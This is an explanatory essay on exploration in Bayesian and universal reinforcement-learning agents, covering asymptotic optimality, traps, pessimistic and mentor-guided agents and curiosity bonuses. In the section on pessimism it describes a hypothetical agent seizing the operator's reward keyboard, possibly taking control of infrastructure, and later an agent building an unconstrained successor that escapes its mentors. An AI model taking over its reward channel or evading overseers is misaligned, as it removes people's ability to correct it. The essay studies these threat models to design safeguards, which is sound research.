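Suppose the agent entered the path infinitely often. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the value of its own behaviour correctly, so the value it estimates at these moments would have to approach zero. But the true environment isn't random, so nothing the agent observes can lower that environment's weight below its starting value, w. In that environment the agent could have stayed at work and had a value of 1/2, so its estimate can never fall below w/2 and therefore can't approach zero. This contradiction means that after a certain time the agent never enters the path again.

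A second environment is identical up to that time, but afterward the path leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent cannot notice the change, so it stays at its job with a value of 1/2 when it could have had nearly 1.

Aslanides and colleagues saw something similar in a program that approximates AIXI. They placed it in mazes of ten by ten tiles, where an unmarked tile gave 100 points three times out of four and the program lost one point for walking over an empty tile. Averaged over 50 runs, the program had practically stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In a larger maze it stayed at a poor source of reward and never found the better one. How much of a maze it explored depended on its hypotheses. If they all had the correct layout and only one source, it stayed at that source once it found it. If they also differed in layout and number of sources, it sometimes left a source to look for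 a better one.

### What "eventually optimal" means

If Bayes-optimal agents can stop too early, one might look for an agent that is sure to do well in the end, whatever its prior. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of this goal. Let $V^{*}_t$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the agent's position at step t, and $V^{\pi}_t$ the value of the agent's own policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class,

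$$V^{*}_t - V^{\pi}_t \to 0,$$

and *weakly* asymptotically optimal if only the average of this gap over time goes to zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(V^{*}_t - V^{\pi}_t\bigr) \to 0.$$

When chance is involved, this must happen with probability 1. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and an agent presses the bad one only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 20 mistakes in its first million steps, and it is weakly optimal. It isn't strongly optimal, because with a discount factor of 0.99 its value is still about 0.01 too low at each mistake.

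Both definitions cover every environment in the class, however improbable the agent considers it. They also compare the agent only with what is possible from its current position. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that has entered an inescapable hell therefore counts as optimal, since no agent could do better from there.

An agent that never randomises cannot be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter prove this with two buttons, "up", which gives a reward of 1/2, and "down", which gives none. At a discount factor of 0.99, the next 29 steps carry just over a quarter of the total weight of future rewards, so pressing "down" 29 times in a row lowers the agent's value by at least an eighth. A strongly optimal agent can't keep doing that, so after some step T it never does it again. But in another computable environment, 29 consecutive presses of "down"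 after step T unlock a reward of 1. The agent never makes those presses, so its value stays at 0.5, when pursuing the reward would raise it to about 0.75.

That second environment is a long-shot hypothesis about a 29-press code. The argument works because the agent's plan is fixed, which makes T a definite number. An agent that explores at step t with probability 1/t has no such T. Its probability of exploring shrinks to zero, but the probabilities add up to infinity, so it never stops exploring for good.

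### Agents that never quite stop exploring

An agent must keep exploring forever, and for long enough each time. Since a code may start working at any moment and may take many steps to enter, Leike argues that an asymptotically optimal agent must spend an entire effective horizon exploring, infinitely often. If the agent doesn't randomise and its horizon grows in proportion to its age, each of these periods takes up a fixed share of its life so far, so even its average performance doesn't approach the optimum.

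Thompson sampling meets the requirement because it follows each hypothesis it draws for a whole horizon. Leike and colleagues proved that its expected shortfall goes to zero. Leike left open whether it is weakly optimal in Lattimore and Hutter's sense, though Cohen and colleagues describe it that way. Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. In one of Leike's examples, the agent keeps setting out on a pointless two-step detour. After the first step, it is committed to the second even though it could turn back. At a discount factor of 0.99, this lowers its value by at least 0.005 infinitely often.

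Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp alternates between earning and learning. It measures what an experiment teaches by the *information gain*, the amount by which its posterior changes:

$$\text{gain} = \sum_{\nu} w_{\text{after}}(\nu)\,\log_2\frac{w_{\text{after}}(\nu)}{w_{\text{before}}(\nu)}.$$

BayesExp follows the best available expedition for a whole effective horizon whenever that expedition's expected gain is above a threshold, which slowly falls to zero. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

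The four-button keypad has a million possible codes, with a one per cent chance that one of them works. In a horizon of 459 steps, the agent can test about 46 codes, for a total expected information gain of about 12 millionths of a bit. BayesExp ignores the keypad until its threshold drops below that figure, then starts trying codes. It would do this whatever the size of the prize, and even if it thought a working code was more likely to do harm than to bring a reward.

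The search doesn't take up all of the agent's time because there is a limited amount to learn. The agent's total uncertainty about this keypad is 0.28 bits, so on average it can make at most 280 expeditions with an expected gain of a thousandth of a bit or more. The same reasoning applies to all computable environments if the total uncertainty in the prior is finite. BayesExp is weakly optimal as long as its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

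Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, reached the stronger goal with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. At each step, Inq considers expeditions of every length, including those it could have begun a few steps earlier. It takes the next action of a given m-step expedition with probability

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^{2}(m+1)},\;\; \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

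where η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action.

Unlike BayesExp, Inq never commits to a whole expedition. To complete one of m steps, it has to choose that expedition m times in a row. Its value therefore doesn't drop sharply whenever it starts a long expedition, which makes strong optimality possible as long as the agent doesn't become more and more far-sighted. The probability of exploring goes to zero as the agent runs out of things to learn. By then, it can predict the results of even the actions it doesn't take.

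Inq explores extremely slowly. For a ten-step expedition, the first term is 1/1,100, so the chance of choosing it ten times in a row is at best about one in 10^30. Inq will eventually enter every ten-press code, but only because the theorem assumes unlimited time. As Leike points out, an agent's behavior over any finite number of steps doesn't affect whether it is asymptotically optimal, so it can be arbitrarily lazy for any finite period.

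In the mazes of Aslanides and his colleagues, Thompson sampling did worse than the approximation to AIXI, even though it has the guarantee that AIXI lacks. It chose a tile, walked there and waited to see whether a reward appeared. It could also plan only six steps ahead, so it could do nothing useful when it sampled a hypothesis that put the reward further away. The difference was smaller when both agents had the same computing time and could plan ten steps ahead.

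Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, present an agent called AIQI that, unlike AIXI and the earlier universal agents, doesn't maintain a model of its environment. They prove that it eventually comes within any chosen distance ε of optimal if its hypotheses include the truth. Their method gives the same kind of result for Self-AIXI, an agent related to AIXI, without the special assumptions an earlier proof needed.

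### What curiosity does to the cat

In their later paper on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues showed that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent makes every event, including its own destruction, either happen or become inaccessible, with probability 1. The result assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action has a value that approaches the maximum of 1. An environment where the agent's value never rises above 0.5 meets this assumption.

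In the theorem, an event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. For instance, if the agent could always walk off a cliff, its destruction is accessible.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything over and over. Suppose it presses a certain button exactly seven times in its whole life. Now imagine an environment identical to the real one until the eighth press, after which every reward is 1. This environment is computable and consistent with everything the agent has experienced. If it were the true one, the agent would act exactly as before and stay at 0.5 forever, even though one more press would raise the value to 1. The agent would then not be asymptotically optimal there, but the definition requires it to be so in every computable environment. It must therefore press the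 button an eighth time, and by the same argument a ninth.

For a ten-press code, the proof goes one press at a time, because an impatient agent might not pursue a distant heaven. The agent must make the first press infinitely often, because heaven might follow immediately. It must then also follow the first press with the second infinitely often, and so on to the end of the code.

Suppose some plan destroys the agent one time in a thousand. The agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts, and less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Since it never stops trying the plan, it is certain to be destroyed eventually, unless it first loses the opportunity to try. Cohen and his co-authors call an agent that has lost the opportunity *incapacitated*, and compare it to a mental hospital patient who isn't allowed a pen by the staff.

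An agent can meet the definition of "incapacitated" without losing any useful ability. If the world became steadily safer, so that every plan's chance of destroying the agent shrank towards zero, destruction would count as inaccessible. But the agent would need to be in such a world already, or to reach one before its experiments killed it.

The environments in this proof are long-shot hypotheses, in each of which one particular sequence of actions leads to a heaven. A Bayes-optimal agent can dismiss them because they are so improbable, but an asymptotically optimal agent can't, because its guarantee applies regardless of probability. Capping rewards doesn't help, since the proof requires only a reward of 1 forever.

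The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents because it requires the situation to recur with a frequency that doesn't fall to zero. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, even if a heaven is within reach. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Leike states the dilemma in his thesis, in words suggested by Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

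### How much exploration is right?

Cohen and his co-authors consider it reasonable that AIXI may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends adding an exploration component such as Thompson sampling to make up for a bad prior. This gets the agent to try actions that its prior wrongly predicts will trap it in a permanently bad state, but it also leads the agent to try actions that really will.

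An example of Hutter's shows why no rule can get this right without a prior. The agent has to choose once between two doors. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to a reward of 0 forever, and in another world the rewards are swapped. Whichever door the agent chooses, it loses one unit per step in one of the two worlds. If it chooses at random, its expected loss in one of them is still at least half a unit per step. It can't correct a mistake afterwards, so only its belief about which world is more likely can justify a choice.

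Armstrong had hoped it might be easier to find a minimum rate of exploration that works for most priors than to find a good prior. A reader objected with an example from physics. Suppose two theories fit every observation so far, and the only experiment that could distinguish between them will destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether to do the experiment depends on how probable the first theory is, which a fixed rate of exploration doesn't account for. The reader added that an agent with the correct prior wouldn't need a minimum rate, because it would already explore as much as it should.

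### What ergodicity hides

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids these results by assuming *ergodicity*, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1 if it acts suitably. The environment then has no traps, so the agent can safely try everything. The assumption is reasonable for a video game that restarts whenever the player loses. Even a Bayes-optimal agent becomes strongly optimal in an environment with finitely many ergodic states if its prior covers only such environments and its horizon keeps growing.

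However, a mistake can still be serious even if the agent can eventually return. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gives everything more than 1,000 steps away a combined weight of less than one part in 20,000. A place that takes 1,000 steps to leave is practically a trap for this agent, and an ergodic environment can contain any number of such places.

Leike uses a different condition, *recoverability*. Suppose an agent behaves as badly as possible up to step t and then switches to the best policy. In a recoverable environment, it loses less and less as t grows, compared with an agent that followed the best policy all along. If the environment is recoverable and the discounting satisfies some technical conditions, an agent whose expected shortfall goes to zero also has a regret per step that goes to zero. Recoverability is hard to meet with a fixed discount factor. If every mistake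 takes ten steps to repair and the discount factor is 0.99, an agent of any age loses nearly a tenth of its value by making one. This loss shrinks only if the agent becomes more far-sighted with age or mistakes become easier to repair.

Methods built on simplifying assumptions often still work tolerably well when the assumptions are slightly wrong. Cohen and his co-authors give the example of an algorithm that expects normally distributed noise, which often does only a little worse with another kind. They warn that the assumption of ergodicity is different, because an algorithm that relies on it has no reason to avoid an irreversible mistake. They propose leaving the exploring to a mentor.

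## Can pessimism or a trusted mentor keep exploration in check?

Suppose an operator watches an agent and types its reward into a keyboard. The agent's experience fits at least two hypotheses equally well, one that the reward depends on how satisfied the operator is, and another that it is whatever number someone enters at that keyboard. If the second is true, the agent could earn the maximum reward forever by taking over the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that an ordinary Bayesian agent would gain by trying to take over the keyboard, because it could adjust its strategy once it knew which hypothesis was true. They add that keeping control of the keyboard could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure.

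The agent needs little confidence in the keyboard hypothesis to test a ten-press code. Suppose the takeover takes ten steps without reward, the agent's job yields 0.6 per step, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the operator lets the agent return to its job after a failure, the attempt is worthwhile when the hypothesis has a probability above about 0.16.

A pessimistic agent judges a plan by the worst outcome among the hypotheses it takes seriously. Seizing the keyboard would earn little if the reward depends on the operator's satisfaction, so the agent stays at work, however much seizing it would earn under the other hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter prove theorems about the worst-case rule, but they present this argument informally and don't claim to have settled the matter.

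### The worst of the likely hypotheses

The agent ranks its hypotheses by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their total probability exceeds a fixed share β, such as 0.95. Call this set M. The agent then follows the policy with the best worst case in M:

$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in M} V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the value of policy π under hypothesis ν, on a scale from 0 to 1.

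The four-button keypad is dead with probability 0.99. At a β of 0.95, M contains only the dead keypad, and the agent works instead of testing codes. Raising β to 0.995 adds about half a million codes to M, but the agent still works, whatever the size of the prize, because testing a code is a waste if the keypad is dead.

The protection fails if M excludes the unfavourable hypothesis. Suppose the keyboard hypothesis has a probability of 0.96 and the satisfaction hypothesis 0.04. At a β of 0.95, M contains only the keyboard hypothesis, and the agent goes for the keyboard. More experience at work won't help, since both hypotheses predict the same rewards until somebody interferes. The agent needs a β above 0.96 to consider both.

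Cohen and Hutter prove that with β close enough to 1, the agent probably never causes an unprecedented event. The event can be anything that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory, such as the first entry of a ten-press code. For each such event, the agent's hypotheses include a copy of the true environment that behaves identically until the event and gives no reward from then on. These copies act as a safeguard here, although the dogmatic prior uses the same kind of copy to trap an agent in a routine.

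Until the event happens, the twin predicts as well as the true environment does, so its probability stays a fixed fraction c of the true environment's. As long as M includes the twin, an action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks another action, or asks a mentor to act if every action has a worst-case value of zero. The mentor may be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

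If w is the prior probability of the true environment, the chance that the agent itself ever sets such a precedent is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

If c is one in a thousand and w is one in a million, keeping this chance below one per cent requires a β of 0.99999999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a while, which raises the probability of the true environment before the agent takes over.

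Pessimism alone would limit the agent to what it already knew, so it also defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better. At each step, the agent samples one hypothesis about the environment and one about the mentor's policy from its posteriors, and calculates what the mentor would earn if both were true. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the mentor's estimate is 0.8 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the agent defers 15 per cent of the time.

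In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it defers goes to zero, though the theorems don't give a rate. It can also do better. In one example, heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

We can only guess how far a pessimistic agent would surpass a human mentor in a complicated world. Cohen and Hutter expect a 99 per cent pessimistic agent to exploit patterns that are at least 99 per cent likely to be real, and they think people miss such patterns very often. But none of the million keypad codes is anywhere near that likely to work, so if one does, the agent will probably find out only if the mentor tries it.

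### Sending the mentor first

Cohen and colleagues proposed a different division of labour after proving that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. Their agent, Mentee, isn't pessimistic. When it acts for itself it maximises expected reward, and when it needs to explore it hands control to a mentor. At any step, its probability of deferring is

$$\sum_{m \geq 1}\;\sum_{0 \leq k < m} \frac{\min(1,\; \eta\,G_{m,k}/m)}{m^{2}(m+1)}.$$

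Here $G_{m,k}$ is the information the agent could expect to gain from following the mentor for m steps, starting k steps ago, and η is a constant. The formula resembles the one for Inq, but Inq explores by following whichever policy would give it the most information. Mentee counts only what it would learn about the environment and the mentor's behavior by letting the mentor act.

As with Inq, the probability of deferring goes to zero as the agent runs out of things to learn. By then, Mentee can predict what the mentor would earn, so if it kept earning less, it would switch to copying the mentor. Its value therefore eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, provided its planning horizon stays bounded.

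Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee in ten-by-ten grids. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. Each tile had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. All the learners planned six steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99.

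Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and its own mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of its steps. The other learners explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's main weakness was that it returned slowly to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

So a mentor who knows nothing about where the rewards are can still be very useful. But the comparison was uneven, because only Mentee had help from a mentor who knew where the traps were. The experiment also left out a plain Bayesian agent, which might have avoided some traps by giving up exploration early.

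Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee's safety guarantee covers only exploration, and that the agent could still enter a trap by generalising badly while it exploits. Exploitation can also include searching for information, because a Bayes-optimal plan already accounts for the information's value. If expected reward favours a four-month search through the keypad codes, Mentee counts the search as exploitation and doesn't consult the mentor. It would try the Oxford keyboard for the same reason. The mentor replaces the extra exploration needed for asymptotic optimality, but not the long shots that already maximise expected reward.

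### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) combines a mentor with a simpler kind of pessimism. Its agent maximises expected reward under a complexity prior, as AIXI does. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow rewards from −L to 1, where L is a large number chosen by the designer. After long experience of ordinary rewards, the agent expects more of them as long as it sticks to what is familiar. It also believes that trying something new could bring a reward as low as −L but no higher than 1.

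Unless a mentor is already in charge, the agent does the following at step t.

1. It calculates the highest expected value that any policy offers. If this is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action for this step.
2. With probability t^(−1/3), it hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for ln t / (6(1 − g)) steps, where g is the discount factor.
3. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected value.

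The first rule is for safety. The second lets the agent discover good strategies that the mentors know and it would otherwise have missed.

To see how −L outweighs a promise, suppose L is 100 and the agent's job yields 0.5 per step. It gives probability q to the hypothesis that a certain code brings a reward of 1 forever, and probability p to the hypothesis that entering the code brings −100 forever. Leaving aside the time the test takes, entering the code changes the agent's value by

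$$0.5\,q - 100.5\,p.$$

A threat therefore outweighs a promise unless the promise is more than 201 times as likely. If rewards were limited to the range from 0 to 1, a threat and a promise would cancel out at equal probabilities. Even if the code were certain to bring either the best outcome or the worst, its value would be 1 − 101p, where p is the probability of the worst, and this is less than the job's value once p exceeds 0.5 per cent. A mugger can't offset the threat with a bigger offer, since no hypothesis allows a reward above 1. If the agent faces a 2 per cent chance of −100 forever whatever it does, its best expected value is at most about −1, and a mentor takes over.

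The safety theorem explains why p can't be negligible for something both new and simple to describe. Suppose a short program reads the history and stops the first time anyone enters a ten-press code. Take any hypothesis that fits the past, and add the rule that every reward is −L once this program stops. The new hypothesis fits the past just as well, so experience can't have refuted it. Its prior weight falls by only about as many bits as the extra program takes to write. The endless supply of hypotheses that makes exploration look attractive can therefore also deter it.

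If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event, and C is a constant that depends on the programming language, the agent's own optimising never causes the event before a mentor does, provided that

$$L \geq 2^{K+C}.$$

Unlike the 2020 result, this one doesn't weaken when the true environment is complicated. A single demonstration by a mentor doesn't necessarily allow the agent to copy it. If L is a thousand times the minimum, the agent can't cause the event by its own choice until at least the 37th occurrence.

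### What the handcuffs cost

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent learns to keep up with its best mentor. Its regret over T steps is of order T^(2/3 + ε) for arbitrarily small ε > 0, so the regret per step goes to zero. This regret compares what the agent achieves with what a mentor could achieve from the agent's current position, so it doesn't count opportunities the agent has already lost or anything no mentor knows how to do.

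The mentors withdraw slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are in charge more than half the time for roughly the first 23 million steps, still about a quarter of the time after a billion steps, and 4 per cent of the time after a trillion. The safety rule adds little to their time in charge. If L is 100 and the true environment has a prior weight of 2^(−100), the rule applies on average to at most about 690,000 steps over the agent's whole life.

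The performance theorem is weak at realistic timescales. With those same numbers and a single mentor, its bound on the total squared shortfall is larger than the worst possible shortfall for about the first 2.6 × 10^19 steps. The agent may do far better than the bound, but the guarantee gets weaker as L increases. To rule out an unprecedented event that takes 50 bits to describe, L must be at least 2^50, even if C is zero. The performance bound is then uninformative for the first 10^97 steps. The theorems therefore don't give designers a strong safety guarantee and a useful performance guarantee at the same time.

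Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent is uncomputable, but they hope that existing machine-learning methods can approximate it. They call for experiments to see whether the balance between performance and safety can be tuned for real tasks. They also point out that the agent treats good and bad novelties alike, so the rule that prevents disasters will also prevent outcomes that require more skill than any mentor has.

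This protection depends on the mentors never causing a bad event themselves, which is hard to ensure because each mentor takes over in situations that other policies have created. The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

The lopsided range may also make the agent vulnerable to threats. If it assigns a one per cent probability to a stranger's threat of −100 forever, the value of refusing falls by about 1, which is twice what the job is worth. An agent that nobody can tempt with a larger prize might therefore still give in to a threat, unless giving in looked equally dangerous or a mentor stepped in.

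### Hypotheses that leave something open

All these guarantees assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, relaxes that assumption by letting a hypothesis be incomplete. Instead of one probability distribution over what happens next, it specifies a set of them. "This button pays between 30 and 70 per cent of the time" can be a hypothesis even if nothing determines where in that range the figure will fall. The value of action a under hypothesis H is its expected reward in the least favourable case:

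$$f_H(a) = \min_{\mu \in H(a)} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\text{reward}].$$

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure an agent's regret against the best value that a true hypothesis guarantees. The environment may change over time and respond to the agent's past behaviour, as long as it stays within what the hypothesis allows. For two families of problems, including repeated tasks with finitely many states, they prove that regret grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which studied the simpler case of slot machines, also left efficient computation as an open question.

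This kind of pessimism doesn't discourage long shots, because the agent must have low regret under every hypothesis on its list. Suppose the list contains a million hypotheses, each of which guarantees that one particular code produces a reward. To keep its regret low, the agent must find the working code if there is one, so it has to try the codes. It assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, but it can't assume that the favourable hypotheses are false. By contrast, Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids the keypad because it takes the worst case across hypotheses.

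Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). It handles only stateless problems, in which one choice doesn't affect the circumstances of the next. The agent can average over some possibilities using probabilities and take the worst case over others. When an observation rules out a course of events, the agent records the value it had assigned to that course. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan, which agents that ignore small probabilities have trouble doing.

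In one test, a first button gave a reward between 30 and 70 per cent of the time and a second between 40 and 80 per cent, and the rates could change at every step. The agent always chose the second button because it guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. It would have done so even if the first button had kept rewarding it more often, because an adversary could be luring it to that button before lowering the rate. A Bayesian agent that spread its probability evenly over both ranges would make the same choice.

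A second test included a real trap. One of two buttons gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the 70 per cent button also had a small chance of causing a 1,000-unit loss. Aryal and colleagues compared Bayesian agents, which assigned a probability to being in a risky world, with an infra-Bayesian agent, which did not assign one and prepared for the worse case.

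| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the Bayesian agent with an accurate prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent, which reasons from the worst case. The infra-Bayesian agent did better only when the Bayesian agent's prior was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. When nearly all the worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had about a hundred times the regret of the Bayesian agent. Its regret of 39.6 equals 99 presses of the poorer button, at 0.4 regret each. It avoided the better button almost throughout, much as Garrabrant's agent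 avoids the wolves.

Somebody also has to decide which possibilities belong in the set. The infra-Bayesian agent did well in risky worlds because its designers had included the trap. If the set had contained only safe worlds, the agent would have had no reason to avoid the better button. If it had contained a disaster for each button, the worst case would have given the agent little guidance. Aryal and colleagues are working towards problems with several steps, which an agent must be able to handle before it can consider a ten-press code.

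## Do curiosity-driven learning systems waste effort in practice?

Trained systems do waste effort on exploration, sometimes nearly all of it, but rarely because they are pursuing a large but improbable reward. Like the agents discussed so far, an agent might spend years trying codes on a keypad because it expects one of them to bring a large reward for its task. It might also do so because its designers gave it an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus for novelty, surprise or information on top of the task's reward, which it can collect without making any progress on the task.

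Nearly all the laboratory evidence is about intrinsic rewards, and we can learn only a little from it about promised payoffs. Most of the systems below estimate an action's value from rewards they have already received. They don't list hypotheses such as "this code gives a reward of a billion" and weight each reward by its probability. Intrinsic rewards and promised payoffs can even have opposite effects on exploration. An agent with a bonus for surprise soon learns that a dead keypad does nothing and stops trying codes, even though one code might still give a huge reward. The same agent may keep watching random dots on a screen indefinitely without expecting any task reward from them.

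### How the bonuses work

An agent with a bonus learns from the total

$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the task's reward at step t, $i_t$ is the intrinsic reward, and β is a weight that the designer chooses.

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a situation s before. A common formula is

$$i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where N(s) is the number of visits, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. Exact counts are little use in a video game, because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) therefore used a *pseudo-count*. A statistical model gives each screen a probability ρ, which rises to ρ′ after the model sees that screen once more. The pseudo-count is about 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1). If one more look raises the probability by 10 per cent, the pseudo-count is 10,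 as though the agent had seen the screen about ten times.

Another kind of bonus is the error in the agent's prediction of what it will see next:

$$i = \|\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\|^2.$$

Here $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is a list of numbers describing the next screen, and $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$ is the agent's prediction of that list from the current screen and its action.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used an arbitrary question about the present screen instead. They took a neural network f with random settings that never change, and trained a second network $\hat{f}$ to reproduce its output. The bonus is the second network's error:

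$$i = \|\hat{f}(s) - f(s)\|^2.$$

The second network copies the first one well on screens like those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty.

None of these formulas depends on how likely the agent is to find a task reward. Testing a code on the four-button keypad costs ten units of wages. Suppose the designer pays a bonus of 18/√N for entering a code for the Nth time. The first three entries of each code earn 18, 12.7 and 10.4 units, and the fourth earns 9. If the agent enters a code whenever the bonus exceeds the wages lost, it will enter all 1,048,576 codes three times each, even if it is certain that the keypad is dead. This takes about a year at one press per second.

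### The noisy television

Unlike a count-based bonus, a bonus for prediction error may never fade. Suppose a television shows a white or black screen at random, with equal probability, and the agent codes white as 1 and black as 0. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25, however many screens the agent has seen. If the bonus is β times this error and β is 5, watching television earns a bonus of 1.25 per step forever. An agent that could earn a reward of 1 per step from its task will watch television instead. This choice doesn't depend on a false belief. The agent already predicts the screen as well as possible, and it may know that watching earns no task reward.

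According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this problem emerged soon after Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested it by putting a television in a maze. Their agent earned task reward only by crossing the maze's nine rooms to reach a goal. Before the television was added, the agent never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, but typically learned to reach it every time with one. When the researchers added the television and let the agent change the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal with enough training.

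Curiosity-driven agents can get stuck on randomness even without a television. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, the player looks for treasure in a series of rooms full of traps. Researchers make the game slightly random by sometimes repeating the player's previous action. In the study of random network distillation, Burda and colleagues found that an agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't reliably predict which room its next step would leave it in, so its prediction error, and therefore its bonus, stayed high. Its average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

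Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared several bonuses on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell shows a picture made of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half of the grid, a cell always shows the same picture. In the right half, it shows a new random picture on every visit. The best prediction there is 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves an error of

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.5^2} \approx 7.07$$

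however long the agent trains. Each agent explored for 35,000 steps. The table gives its final error in predicting the pictures in the left half, which it could have learned perfectly, averaged over five runs.

| What the agent received a bonus for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the pictures | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
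| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error above a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Error above the true level of the noise | 1.74 |

The agent given a bonus for prediction error moved into the random half within a few thousand steps and stayed there. It ended up no better at predicting the left half than an agent that guesses 0.5 for every pixel. An agent that moved at random did far better, though Bhaskara and Wang point out that random movement is hard to beat on a grid without obstacles.

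The results also qualify the original argument that noise wouldn't attract an agent using random network distillation, because the fixed network always gives the same answer for the same screen. A source of noise keeps producing new screens. There are 2^200 possible pictures on this grid, so the random half almost never repeats one, and every picture there looks novel. When the networks received only the agent's position, the method did slightly better than random movement.

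### Surprise and information

An agent can avoid being drawn to noise if its bonus depends on what it learns instead of how surprised it is. Aslanides and colleagues tested both kinds of reward in their mazes, using Bayesian agents that cared about nothing else. As before, ξ(e) is the probability of an observation e under the agent's mixture of hypotheses. An *entropy-seeking* agent gets the reward

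$$-\log_2 \xi(e) \quad\text{or}\quad -\xi(e),$$

both of which are higher for less probable observations. An *information-seeking* agent's reward is the fall in the uncertainty of its beliefs,

$$\mathrm{Ent}(w_{\text{before}}) - \mathrm{Ent}(w_{\text{after}}), \qquad \mathrm{Ent}(w) = -\sum_{\nu} w_\nu \log_2 w_\nu .$$

In a world without randomness, these agents behave much alike, because only a gap in an agent's knowledge can surprise it. They behave differently in front of the random television. Suppose an agent starts out considering every possible share of white screens equally likely. The first screen gives it 0.28 bits of information on average. After a hundred screens, half of them white, the next one gives about 0.007 bits, and after ten thousand, about 0.00007, but the surprise is still one bit per screen.

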